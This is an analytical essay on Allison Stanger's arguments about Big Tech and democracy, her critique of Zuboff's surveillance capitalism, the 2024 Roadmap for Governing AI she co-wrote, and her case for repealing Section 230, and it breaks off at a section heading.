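# Allison Stanger on Big Tech, democracy and the governance of AI

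## Citizens, consumers and surveillance: Stanger's argument to 2021

Allison Stanger is an American political scientist at Middlebury College in Vermont. She studies what happens to democratic government when private companies do public work, and since about 2020 she has focused mainly on large technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon. She argues that these companies now decide things that citizens of a democracy expect to settle through voting and law, such as who may address a mass audience and who may look through private records. Voters did not choose them for this role, and the parts of the US Constitution that limit power over speech and privacy do not bind them. Based on this argument, she has made proposals on personal data, the governance of artificial intelligence and Section 230, the 1996 US provision that stops courts from treating online services as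 the publisher or speaker of what others post.

### From contractors to platforms

Stanger came to technology from the study of government outsourcing. Middlebury's page *Allison Stanger* lists a first degree in actuarial science and mathematics, a graduate diploma in economics from the London School of Economics, and a master's in Soviet studies and a doctorate in political science from Harvard. In *One Nation Under Contract* (2009) she described how contractors became an integral part of American foreign policy, often "in scandalous ways", as the Carnegie Council put it when she spoke there in 2010. In June 2010 she testified before the Commission on Wartime Contracting, which was asking whether private contractors were performing "inherently governmental functions". By the end of that September she had also testified on government contracting to the Senate Budget Committee, and on the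 Treasury's use of private contractors to the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had set up to oversee the 2008 financial rescue.

Her next book, *Whistleblowers* (2019), ran from George Washington's time to Donald Trump's. She has also written on Edward Snowden, who had himself worked for a contractor when he exposed the surveillance programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), some of which drew on data from internet companies. By 2017, according to a profile on Forty Over 40, she was already writing a book called *Consumers Versus Citizens*. The book she now has under contract with Yale University Press, the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard reports, bears the title *Who Elected Big Tech?*

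The old question also applies to the new field, where it is harder to answer. When a government department hires a contractor, it writes the terms, pays the bills and can cancel the contract. No department hired Facebook to host political debate or Google to store family papers, so there is no contract through which voters could hold either company to account, even indirectly.

### Whom the Constitution binds

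All of Stanger's later work rests on the fact that the First and Fourth Amendments restrict government but not private companies acting on their own account. The First forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Fourth forbids it to make unreasonable searches and seizures. If Facebook deletes a post, the user has no First Amendment claim against the company. The Supreme Court confirmed the general rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), holding that the First Amendment does not bind a private body merely because it hosts other people's speech.

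Stanger illustrates the loss of Fourth Amendment protection with a file that moves from a laptop to the cloud. While the file is on a machine at home, the government must justify a search to a court. Stanger argues that an owner who uploads it exchanges a constitutional protection for a company's promise, and that most Americans do not realise this. This overstates the loss of protection against the police. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a third party such as a bank, but courts have since limited that rule. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails held by a provider, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one for a phone's long-term location history. Stanger's argument therefore applies mainly to the company, whose own access to the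 file depends on its terms of service and on ordinary statutes.

### Citizen first, consumer second

Stanger set out her position in *Consumers versus Citizens in Democracy's Public Sphere*, published in July 2020 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. She began with a mismatch between statistical machine learning, which predicts what one person will do from what others with similar data have done, and liberal democracy, which protects people as individuals. A court, for example, may not convict a defendant because people who resemble him are usually guilty. Opacity widens the mismatch, because trade secrets, specialist knowledge and the software's probabilistic design make it hard for a person to find out why a system sorted her as it did, and so to contest the result.

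Stanger then turned to the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt. Behaviourism explains people's actions by stimulus and response, and in *The Human Condition* Arendt worried less that it was false than that it might come true, because people whom institutions manage as predictable creatures may become predictable. Stanger also took from Arendt the idea that the American founders drew on Greece and Rome for their model of the citizen, a person who takes part in public affairs. She contrasted the citizen with the bourgeois, who pursues private economic interests, and acknowledged that the founders had excluded women and Black Americans from their model. For the bourgeois side, she quoted Louis Brandeis, the early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice, who described a consumer so "servile, self-indulgent, indolent, ignorant" that advertisers can steer him at will.

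Stanger argued that a public that lets companies pursue profit without regard to consequences puts producers above citizens, and that people who hand over personal data for a free service or a better price put their interests as consumers above their interests as citizens. Nobody intends either result. She thought companies could not correct the problem on their own because profit and the public interest too often diverge. She cited Facebook's leaders, who played down Russian interference in the 2016 election until the press forced the matter into the open. She was equally doubtful about Facebook's new oversight board, which was to review decisions on removing content, because she thought some functions of courts belong to government alone. "Nobody elected or appointed Silicon Valley," she wrote. She wanted public pressure and regulation, and she asked computer scientists to act as citizens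 too.

Her main illustration of the divergence is the dispute between Apple and the FBI in early 2016. The FBI wanted Apple's help to unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. Apple refused. Stanger attributed the refusal to Apple's foreign customers, who will not pay extra for a phone that the US government can open, whereas American citizens have an interest in preventing the next attack. But Apple argued that software built to defeat the lock on one phone would endanger the others, and Americans have an interest as citizens in keeping their own phones secure, regardless of Apple's sales. The government dropped its demand after an outside party opened the phone, so no court settled which interest should prevail. The episode still supports Stanger's narrower point that a company with a world market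 was making a decision about American public safety on commercial grounds.

A deeper difficulty with the contrast between consumer and citizen is how much people really choose. Stanger closed her article by calling citizenship a choice that everyone must make. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, reports in *Caveat Usor* that substantial majorities favoured stronger privacy or more control over personal data in 46 of the 48 most prominent surveys on the subject in the United States and Europe between 2008 and 2016. In a 2015 survey, 91 percent of respondents disagreed that a discount was a fair return for data collected without their knowledge, and 55 percent thought even improved services an unfair exchange. Zuboff concludes that people use these services because they have no comparable alternative and do not know what the companies do with the data. Design also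 plays a part. In *Surveillance Capitalism, Deceptive Designs, and Epistemic Rights*, Glenster cites a 2024 European review that put the cost of manipulative interfaces to consumers in the European Union at 7.9 billion euros a year.

A critic of Zuboff in The New Atlantis points out that someone who gets a reliable search engine in return for data has received something of real value, and people do go on using it. Even so, the surveys weaken Stanger's contrast between consumers and citizens, because the respondents judged the exchange as customers and thought it a bad one. On data collection, then, people mostly want the same thing as consumers and as citizens, and they aren't getting it. The contrast works better where people enjoy what they receive and the harm falls elsewhere, as when a lively news feed pleases each of its readers but coarsens the debate they share. Her case for regulation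 is therefore stronger than her appeal to individual choice.

### Was there a coup?

Stanger next made the argument as part of digital humanism, a movement centred on Vienna which holds that human values and democratic institutions should shape digital technology. She is a founding member of the movement, which grew from a workshop there in April 2019. She wrote *The Real Cost of Surveillance Capitalism* (2022), a critique of Zuboff, for the collection *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, which Springer put online as an open-access book in 2021.

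Zuboff had made the term "surveillance capitalism" famous in a 2019 book. By her account, Google discovered around 2000 that the data people left behind when searching could predict which advertisements they would click. Google began to collect far more of this data than it needed to improve the service, used it to make predictions, and sold advertisers the benefit of those predictions. Its revenue rose by 3,590 percent in the four years before it went public in 2004, and other companies copied the method.

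*The Coup We Are Not Talking About* (Zuboff, 2021), published three weeks after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, describes an "epistemic coup", a seizure of control over knowledge. In Zuboff's account, it starts when companies treat people's lives as free raw material and declare the data their own property. This produces epistemic inequality, in which companies can find out far more about a person than she can find out for herself. Chaos follows, as algorithms tuned for profit amplify and target corrupt information until people no longer share a picture of reality. Zuboff thought the United States had reached this stage. The final stage is epistemic dominance, in which private computing systems override democratic government.

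Stanger shared much of Zuboff's alarm but rejected the concept of surveillance capitalism, on four grounds. One was the word "coup". She argued that coups involve soldiers and an intention to seize power, while the technology companies "myopically optimized for shareholder value" and gained political power by accident. Even Trump could still send a mass email after Facebook and Twitter banned him. The point about soldiers does not answer Zuboff, who had already written of a "bloodless coup from above" in *You Are Now Remotely Controlled* (2020). Zuboff also told the journalist Julia Angwin, in an interview published as *Understanding the Threat of "Surveillance Capitalism"* (2021), that her coup involves no gun or violence. The point about intention is better, but Stanger's evidence for it, Mark Zuckerberg's statements that he would welcome regulation, was weak. Zuboff's 2020 essay reports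 that nearly half the Senate received contributions from Facebook, Google or Amazon in 2018. Stanger herself had told computer scientists a year earlier that such companies profit from hiding what they do behind talk of ideals.

She also objected that Zuboff blurs the distinction between voluntary and involuntary surveillance, since Facebook users hand over data in return for a service, while the NSA takes foreigners' data without asking. Stanger allowed that a court might one day find the users' consent void, for instance where Facebook sells the data on or where other apps require a Facebook login. Zuboff's reply, in effect, is that the most valuable data are those no one knowingly gives, such as the pattern of a person's likes or use of exclamation points, and that agreeing to post a photograph hardly amounts to consent to their collection.

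Stanger's remaining objections concern government and capitalism. Zuboff had described a fraternity of intelligence agencies and internet companies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Stanger answered that governments and these companies often clash, as when the platforms silenced a sitting president and when the European Union legislated against them. She also argued that the appetite for data cannot come from capitalism, because China has it too, under a Communist Party that restructures private business empires at will. She took Zuboff to be "mounting a Marxist argument", though she noted that the newspaper essay did not mention Marx.

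On both counts, Zuboff's own words are closer to Stanger's position than Stanger acknowledged. The essay welcomes the European proposals and the American antitrust suits as signs that democracy is beginning to respond. The definition that opens Zuboff's book, reprinted in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), calls surveillance capitalism a "rogue mutation of capitalism", which implies that capitalism was healthy before it mutated. *Caveat Usor* attributes its growth to the absence of law, and *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022) opens with the claim that it "is what happened when US democracy stood down". Stanger's counter-diagnosis, that the real source of the trouble is "the absence of good governance", is nearly the same claim. Critics on the left read Zuboff in the opposite way. In *The Surveillance Business*, an essay for *New Left Review*, Lucas found her too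 kind to capitalism, which she imagines as once having rested on fair exchange, and too quiet about the state's part in building surveillance.

Two errors by Stanger made the distance between her and Zuboff look greater. She remarked in a footnote that Zuboff never defines epistemic rights, but Zuboff's essay explains them as each person's right to know her own experience and to decide who else may know it. In another footnote, Stanger dated Zuboff's two *New York Times* essays five days apart, when they were in fact a year apart, and concluded that they point to very different remedies.

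Stanger and Zuboff disagree mainly over what to do. Stanger's list for the United States includes personal data ownership, a right to be forgotten, liberal education and more transparency in algorithmic judgments, and she thought governments could regulate the resale of data. Zuboff rejects data ownership. She writes that bargaining over who owns the data is like bargaining over how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory. She would outlaw both the extraction of data and the trade in predictions. Stanger's list makes sense if the companies' use of data is a legitimate business that needs rules, but much of it concedes too much if taking the data was never legitimate.

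### China and private government

China is an important example in both texts. In 2020 Stanger relied on a magazine report that every Chinese citizen would receive a "Citizen Score" to determine access to jobs, loans and travel visas. Her chapter added that data from Baidu, the Chinese search company, feeds the country's Social Credit System through a project involving the military.

Later research does not support this. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study for the German institute MERICS, found that individuals would not receive a unified score and that the original plan had never included one. Officials were instead compiling files on whether people and companies comply with the law. The study also found that the government kept private technology companies out of the official system, although Alibaba and others ran their own trust ratings. Researchers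 on The Spectator's podcast *Chinese Whispers* said that e-commerce and social media companies' user data are not connected to the government's records. Some local schemes did use scores. A Stanford brief, *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, describes one that gave city residents and government staff better access to rewards and rural residents more penalties. But *The Grand Experiment*, in The Wire China, reported that authorities had altered or closed many such schemes by late 2023.

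Stanger was repeating what much of the Western press believed, and part of her point still holds. The Chinese state does collect data on a vast scale, and she also cited its use of facial recognition against the Uyghur minority, so surveillance does not need a free market. But the correction removes her best example of company data flowing into a government score. It also weakens the support for a prospect she took from the financier George Soros, that authoritarian states and technology monopolies could merge their surveillance.

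Stanger borrowed the term "private government" from the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to explain what separates China from open societies. In Anderson's view, government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and punish disobedience. It is private when it holds "arbitrary, unaccountable power over those it governs", who have no say in how it runs. Public government answers to the governed through law and constitutional rights. Stanger classed the Chinese regime as private because its leaders deny that the Party can wrongly intrude on an individual. She concluded that Western countries could not copy China's uses of AI without giving up their own values.

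The definition does cover a one-party state, but Anderson devised it for the ordinary American workplace. According to the review of her book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she describes a dictatorship that watches everyone and recognises no "personal or private sphere of autonomy free from sanction", and only then reveals that she means the workplace. Stanger cites that passage for a government that recognises no protected *public* sphere, which replaces Anderson's "private" with its opposite, and she applies the idea only to Beijing. A company that writes its own rules, suspends accounts under them and gives users no vote fits Anderson's description at least as well. Stanger made a claim of that kind only later, when she described technology companies as sovereigns.

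### Europe as a laboratory

Stanger called the harm knowledge inequality. She saw widening gaps between the public and elites, between the strongest companies and the governments that try to regulate them, and between the companies and their users, whose attention and data are the product. The last gap is hard to distinguish from Zuboff's epistemic inequality, but Stanger also treated it as a failure of government that other democracies had begun to repair, which is why she called Europe a "laboratory". The European Union was applying new rules to the same companies in societies much like the American one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. The Digital Services Act would give regulators power to audit the largest platforms. Americans could study the results before rewriting their own laws, including Section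 230.

When Stanger was finishing the chapter in April 2021, the GDPR was in force but the Digital Services Act was still a proposal, which the EU did not adopt until October 2022. The European evidence she described as "already in hand" could therefore come only from the GDPR. Lucas thought little of that evidence. He wrote that organisations everywhere adjusted their newsletter sign-ups and "the data overlords marched on". European results also apply unevenly to the United States. Congress could copy a privacy rule fairly freely, but a rule about what platforms must remove or promote would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which binds Congress but not Facebook.

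## Plurality, power-sharing liberalism and the 2024 roadmap for governing AI

In 2021 Stanger blamed an absence of good governance for the harm that technology companies do, but she said little about which institutions should put it right. She later helped to write a much fuller answer for artificial intelligence. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) sets out a political philosophy and the work it implies for governments. The January 2024 preprint has six authors: Danielle Allen, Sarah Hubbard, Woojin Lim, Allison Stanger, Shlomit Wagman and Kinney Zalesne. They state that they contributed equally, so an outsider cannot tell which proposals are Stanger's. The philosophy comes from Allen, who teaches at Harvard, and her book *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023).

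### The GETTING-Plurality network

The Roadmap came out of GETTING-Plurality, a Harvard research network whose name abbreviates "Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality". According to the Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, the network's members would study both how democracies should govern new technology and how they could use it to govern themselves better. Allen led the network. The Ash Center's *Allen Lab* page lists Stanger as co-director from February 2024 to January 2026, although the preprint gave her that title earlier.

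The network's funders included the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY, Microsoft and Harvard's Ash Center. Microsoft was then the largest investor in OpenAI, and Zalesne had once been co-head of Microsoft's corporate strategy. This is awkward for a paper that proposes to move authority over technology from companies to public bodies, and its "competing interests" statement reads only "Not applicable". Still, much of the Roadmap runs against Microsoft's interests. It calls for antitrust enforcement and for public computing power independent of the private sector, and renting out computing power is one of Microsoft's main businesses. The exception is the proposal to license advanced AI labs. Microsoft had called for licences in May 2023, and opponents of licensing argue that it protects large companies from smaller rivals.

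In their book *Plurality*, E. Glen Weyl, an economist who leads a research group at Microsoft, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, use "plurality" to mean technology that helps people work together across social differences. One chapter, *A Widening Gulf*, opens with Zuboff's remark about a coup from above. Weyl and Tang accept much of that complaint. They think AI concentrates power in governments and small groups of engineers, while social media and cryptocurrencies weaken the ties between citizens. But they also blame democratic governments, which have cut public research spending as a share of the economy and left most new digital services to companies. They note that OpenAI's founders report seeking government money first and turning to private investors after repeated refusals.

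In a transcript on SayIt, Tang describes a possible alternative, recalling a public deliberation on online fakes in which AI software facilitated discussion in 45 rooms. The software showed the people in each room how far they agreed and how their ideas might combine. It also helped the organisers finish a report the same day, which usually takes several days. Whoever designs such software still has some influence, because a summary can leave out an awkward minority view.

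Stanger's documented connection with Weyl is through the *GETTING-Plurality* network. The Safra Center's announcement names both, the Ash Center's event page for the network describes Weyl as its senior advisor, and the Ash Center lists both as presenters at a summit on AI and democracy. They do not appear to have written a paper together, although Stanger has written with Tang about Section 230. Weyl is not an author of the Roadmap, but he co-wrote some of the papers it draws on, including *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* (2023), the source of the Roadmap's list of democratic values, and *How AI Fails Us*, which criticises the pursuit of machines that replace people instead of helping them.

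### From human flourishing to shared power

Allen and colleagues begin with the principles behind existing rules. China requires generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". The European Union sorts uses of AI by risk, and Britain relies on the regulators it already has. In the authors' view, the liberal frameworks protect individuals against harm but give a society little help in deciding what it wants from technology. They propose to fill the gap with one overarching proposition and three corollaries:

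- Technology ought to advance human flourishing.
- Flourishing requires individual autonomy, because people need to chart their own course in life.
- Autonomy requires the values of democratic governance.
- Autonomy also requires a material basis, which includes a place in the economy that gives people some power.

The chain rests on a distinction between negative and positive liberties. Negative liberties protect a person from interference with her body, property, conscience, speech and associations. Positive liberties let her govern her own life and share in governing the community, for instance by voting or running for office. Allen calls her philosophy power-sharing liberalism because it protects positive liberties as fully as negative ones. A privacy law may keep a company out of someone's messages, but it gives her no say over how the company arranges public debate. The roadmap compares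 autocrats who offer prosperity in return for freedom with products that offer convenience to people who no longer understand what is happening to them. Stanger made much the same complaint when she contrasted consumers with citizens.

Few people would deny that technology should advance human flourishing, and most companies say that theirs does. The step from autonomy to democracy is more contentious. The Roadmap argues that because everyone lives under rules made by society, people are autonomous only if they have a chance to shape those rules. But Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher who made the distinction between the two liberties famous, pointed out that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects much personal freedom. One vote among millions also gives nobody much control. The Roadmap's argument survives these objections if participation means more than voting. People who can organise,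 object and stand for office have some power over a government, while the users of a platform have nothing comparable when its owner changes the rules.

The Roadmap's economic proposition favours technology that expands what people can do and keeps them in productive work, on the grounds that such work brings both income and power. This implies, though the Roadmap does not go this far, that a government that let AI replace most workers and sent everyone a cheque would solve only half the problem, because people would have money but no labour to withhold. The proposition is weakest if machines can do most jobs better and more cheaply. Keeping people in those jobs would then mean giving up some output, and the Roadmap does not consider how much a society should be willing to give up.

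### Risks from the system and risks from its use

Allen and colleagues distinguish capabilities risk, which comes from what an AI system itself does, from interaction risk, which comes from how the system combines with people and institutions. Their example is software that helps judges decide on bail. If its makers trained it on records that reflect racial bias, its recommendations will reinforce that bias, which is a capabilities risk. The interaction risk is that if judges hand over more and more of their judgment to the software, the public may stop seeing the courts as legitimate. Removing the bias would not remove the interaction risk and might even increase it, because judges have more reason to defer to a tool they trust.

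The roadmap cites a 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica of a risk score used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The score's developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Statisticians then proved that when the groups' reoffending rates differ, no imperfect score can meet that standard and also make each kind of error equally often in both groups. Someone must therefore choose between standards of fairness, and that choice is political even when the fault seems to lie entirely in the software.

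The distinction matters most for deciding what a regulator should examine. A regulator can find bias by testing the software, but would have to study courtrooms to learn whether judges have stopped thinking for themselves. The roadmap says that current frameworks tend to overlook the second kind of harm, and traces this to rules for medical and behavioural research, which protect individual subjects. It calls for regulators to consider damage to whole systems too, such as a loss of trust in what people see online or a widening gap in power between the public and technology executives.

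### Six tasks for government

The Roadmap divides the work of governing AI into six tasks, one of which is to block and reduce harm. For this task it largely accepts the approach of the EU's AI Act, which regulates particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and leaves the underlying technology mostly alone. But it argues that the Act neglects harm done in making AI, such as poor working conditions and damage to the climate, and has no strategy for dangers that appear as systems grow more powerful. Under the Roadmap's plan, existing agencies, each with staff who understand AI, would enforce existing law, and a new regulator would coordinate them. The Roadmap is inconsistent about this regulator, first calling for a free-standing body and then saying that in the United States it would be the Department of Commerce.

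Another task is to keep control of emergent capabilities, the unexpected abilities that new models may show. The regulator would license labs that expect to produce such models, set standards for testing and security, and decide what a model must pass before release. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run their own tests. They would need computing power that does not belong to the companies under test, and the Roadmap proposes that the Department of Energy fund it. This is the Roadmap's most demanding proposal, and it addresses the knowledge gap between companies and governments that Stanger had already described.

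The proposals against bad actors, such as fraudsters who fake a voice or hackers who look for weak points in infrastructure, are vaguer. The authors recommend more transparency, information sharing between countries, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. They also want to redesign the "digital ecosystem" to limit the production of synthetic content. Tools that prove where an image came from could help with that, but they don't stop someone from producing such content with a freely available model on their own computer.

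Two of the tasks concern public investment. Governments would pay for research into uses of AI that markets may neglect, such as personalised teaching, easier access to expert advice, and tools that put doubtful claims in context. They would also hire more technical staff, and every public AI team would include people with training in ethics. Universities with many science and engineering graduates would come to expect those graduates to do a period of national service during their careers.

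The roadmap's last task is to strengthen democracy, since moving power from companies to agencies achieves little if the public cannot steer the agencies. It recommends non-partisan primaries and either ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates, or approval voting, in which they back as many as they like. A candidate who needs second preferences from a rival's supporters has less reason to insult the rival, and so less use for mass AI-generated attacks. The reasoning is plausible but indirect, and reform has been hard to win. In November 2024 voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon all rejected ranked-choice measures. The roadmap's other recommendation, digital tools for public consultation, has done better. The Ash Center reports that California has passed a law meant to make its state-run deliberation programme last.

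Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) published the final version in the journal *AI and Ethics*, with Omoaholo Omoakhalen, founder of Remake Africa, as a seventh author. Its abstract keeps the six tasks, lists 17 recommendations instead of the preprint's 16, and gives power-sharing liberalism more prominence.

### Agreements between countries

The Roadmap calls for an international accord with two main commitments. Governments would promise not to be the first to use generative AI models against civilians or digital infrastructure, and nobody would release such models as open source without regulation. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would let states govern AI as they liked within their borders, provided they took the no-first-use pledge. The Roadmap also points to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets policy against money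 laundering.

Both models rely on leverage that AI does not readily offer. Nuclear inspectors can measure stocks of uranium, whereas anyone can copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without anything going missing. The Financial Action Task Force can publicly list a country as high-risk, which makes banks elsewhere wary of it. An AI body would need similar leverage, perhaps through access to advanced chips. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have already undermined the ban on unregulated open release by publishing the weights of strong models. Power-sharing liberalism offers little help either. The roadmap concedes that the theory's insistence on political participation is a problem for non-democratic states, so an accord that included China would have to rest on narrower shared interests, such as stability.

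They also suggest that AI companies put representatives of the public on their boards or ask citizens' assemblies to help with decisions. They took the upheaval on OpenAI's board in November 2023 as a sign of how hard it is for a lab to serve both a non-profit mission and private investors.

### Is the quarrel over extreme risk only about organisation?

Some AI policy researchers concentrate on present harms such as bias and invasion of privacy. Others worry more about catastrophes, including existential risk, which Allen and colleagues define as the risk of an event that could overturn the structure and survival of humanity. Allen and colleagues call the choice between these concerns "a false dichotomy, not a genuine philosophical question". Existing agencies can deal with present harms while a new agency or task force watches for emergent dangers, so policymakers can act on both without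 settling the dispute.

This is right for part of the quarrel. An official who investigates biased hiring software and a scientist who tests whether a model can help build a weapon need different skills and legal powers, and they can work at the same time. Some measures, including independent audits and better security at the labs, serve both purposes.

The agencies still need budgets. Suppose a legislature can fund only one more project. Supervising software that decides on welfare benefits would almost certainly spare 10,000 people a wrongful refusal. Testing new models would reduce by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people, which amounts to 1,000 lives saved on average. Which is the better use of the money depends on how far anyone can trust an estimate of one in a million, and on whether such averages should guide public spending at all. These are old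 philosophical questions, and reorganising agencies does not settle them. Allen and colleagues take a side in passing when they write that believers in extreme risk have "taken cues from science fiction" and give priority to unlikely catastrophes, a view that would lead a legislature to give the new agency very little money.

The two programmes can also obstruct each other. Controls on open-source models may keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they make it harder for outside researchers to look for bias. The Roadmap notes a joint statement from Mozilla arguing that openness improves safety. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that interest in extreme risk drew governments closer to the technology industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. Mandatory licences and public testing would meet some of that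 objection, but only if the new agency had enough money and expertise to manage without the industry's help.

### The Roadmap and American law since 2024

The Roadmap's American proposals build on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies with very large computing resources to report to the Department of Commerce, and it set up a White House AI council. The Roadmap proposed turning this reporting requirement into a licensing requirement. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

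The Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing* describes how DOGE, the Trump administration's "Department of Government Efficiency", closed agencies and laid off federal workers. Allen argued that DOGE was acting on an extreme view of the role that technology and a few of its richest leaders should play in the world. Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan* objected that the administration was also cutting research funds when AI policy called for more. Hubbard and Stanger nevertheless sent the White House the network's comments on the AI Action Plan. The Roadmap had assumed a federal government that wanted to regulate and lacked only staff and coordination. The Roadmap did recognize that companies might capture public institutions, but the voting reforms and civic education it proposed would take many years to have an effect.

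State legislatures have filled part of the gap. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

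These duties give the public more information about the labs, which is part of what Allen and colleagues wanted, but they are much weaker than a licence that a regulator could refuse. Developers still write their own safety frameworks. On public computing power, California has come closest to the Roadmap, since SB 53 also created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Protection against present harms has fared worse in Colorado, whose 2024 law on discrimination by AI was the first broad one of its kind in the country. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* notes that the state has since repealed and replaced it. One state is weak evidence, but Colorado's experience suggests that the two agendas can fare differently in politics even when no agency has to choose between them.

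Any law on frontier AI also has to deal with the model that a company uses internally and never releases. A rule that applied only at release would miss it. The Roadmap would cover it, because the licence applies to the lab and testing starts during training. But Allen and colleagues left the criteria for release to a future regulator, so an official who received alarming test results could not use the Roadmap to decide which of them should stop a model.

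## The case for ending Section 230, 2024 to 2026

The Roadmap proposed that governments build new agencies and licensing systems. In 2024 Stanger also argued that Congress should repeal an old law, Section 230. That February she and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, made the case for repeal in *The One Internet Hack That Could Save Everything*, published in Wired. She took the argument to a House committee in April and expanded it that summer in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

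### Hosting and removing

The 26 words at the centre of Section 230 bar courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a diner libels a restaurant in an online review, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the review site. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this protection even to a company that knew about the posts. Someone had advertised merchandise praising the Oklahoma City bombing under Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL, which failed to stop new advertisements from appearing, but he lost his suit against the company.

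A separate clause protects a service that acts "in good faith" to remove material it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. The protection for hosting has no good-faith condition. Neither protection applies to federal crimes, intellectual property claims or content that the service helped to create.

*The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* (Inserra, 2026), a defence of the law for the libertarian Cato Institute, traces it to two lawsuits. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was like a bookshop and not liable for a libel it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, a rival, was liable as a publisher because it had acted as an editor by removing offensive posts. A company could therefore protect itself by not reviewing what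 its users posted. Two members of the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive.

Stanger told the House committee that repeal would take only "deleting twenty-six words". Deleting them would end platforms' protection for hosting users' content but not their protection for removing it. The draft bill she endorsed a month later would have ended both.

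### From immunity to outrage

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Stanger, 2024), delivered on 11 April, Stanger traced the outrage in public debate back to Section 230's legal shield. Companies that face no lawsuits over posts can host vast numbers of them free of charge. They make their money from advertisers, who pay for attention, so they tuned the recommender algorithms that choose what each user sees for engagement, meaning time spent on the platform. People engage most with what enrages them, so the software promotes outrage. Moderate voices then drop out of what Stanger calls the virtual public square, the privately owned spaces where much public debate now takes place. Judges also dismiss suits against platforms under Section 230 before reaching any constitutional question, so the courts never work out what the First Amendment means for online speech.

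Mike Masnick disputed the early steps of this argument in Techdirt's *Has Wired Given Up On Fact Checking*, a reply to the Wired essay. He points out that CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL, the companies in the founding cases, relied largely on subscriptions, and that Netflix pioneered recommendation software for films, not users' posts. His conclusion that the law has nothing to do with advertising goes too far. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, credits the law with enabling the technology giants' business models, and free hosting for billions of people would be a much riskier business without it. But the law doesn't make companies choose those models, and advertisers would still pay for attention after repeal.

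Research on the link between engagement and outrage gives Stanger some support. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those they would have seen in date order, and found that the algorithm amplified angry posts and hostility towards political opponents. But Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a date-ordered feed for three months around the 2020 election and found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes. The users saw less uncivil content on Facebook and more content from untrustworthy sources.

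Masnick points out that the courts have declined chances to narrow the First Amendment. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to create a new exception even for videos of cruelty to animals. Stanger may be right that Section 230 delayed constitutional rulings about platforms, but she had little reason to expect those rulings to support her position.

### Trump's suspension

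In her *Daedalus* essay *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square* (Stanger, 2024), Stanger used the suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021 to show how companies apply their own rules. Twitter had suspended a user who reposted Trump's tweets word for word, but let Trump keep tweeting. Anika Collier Navaroli, who worked on Twitter's safety policy, told the House committee investigating the Capitol attack that the company would have suspended anyone else much earlier. She had warned for months about coded incitement to violence, and on the day of the attack her superiors told her to find a reason to suspend the president.

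Facebook's Oversight Board upheld Trump's suspension in May 2021 but objected that no rule provided for an "indefinite" one. Stanger writes that Facebook never produced the clear rules the board demanded, and that both Facebook and Twitter let Trump back in early 2023 without explanation. This is wrong in several respects. Facebook published penalties for public figures in June 2021, and in January 2023 it explained publicly why it thought the risk had receded. Elon Musk restored Trump's Twitter account in November 2022, after polling users. But a poll is hardly a rule, and Stanger is right on the larger point that a few executives decided whether a president could use the main channels of public debate, and that their decisions changed as the companies' interests and owners changed.

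The episode is weaker support for repeal. Trump sued Twitter, and in 2022 a federal judge dismissed the case mainly because the First Amendment does not bind private companies. He would have lost that argument even without Section 230. After he returned to office in 2025, Meta agreed to settle his parallel suit for $25 million and X (formerly Twitter) agreed to settle for about $10 million, because of his political power rather than the merits of his claims.

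### Two arguments from generative AI

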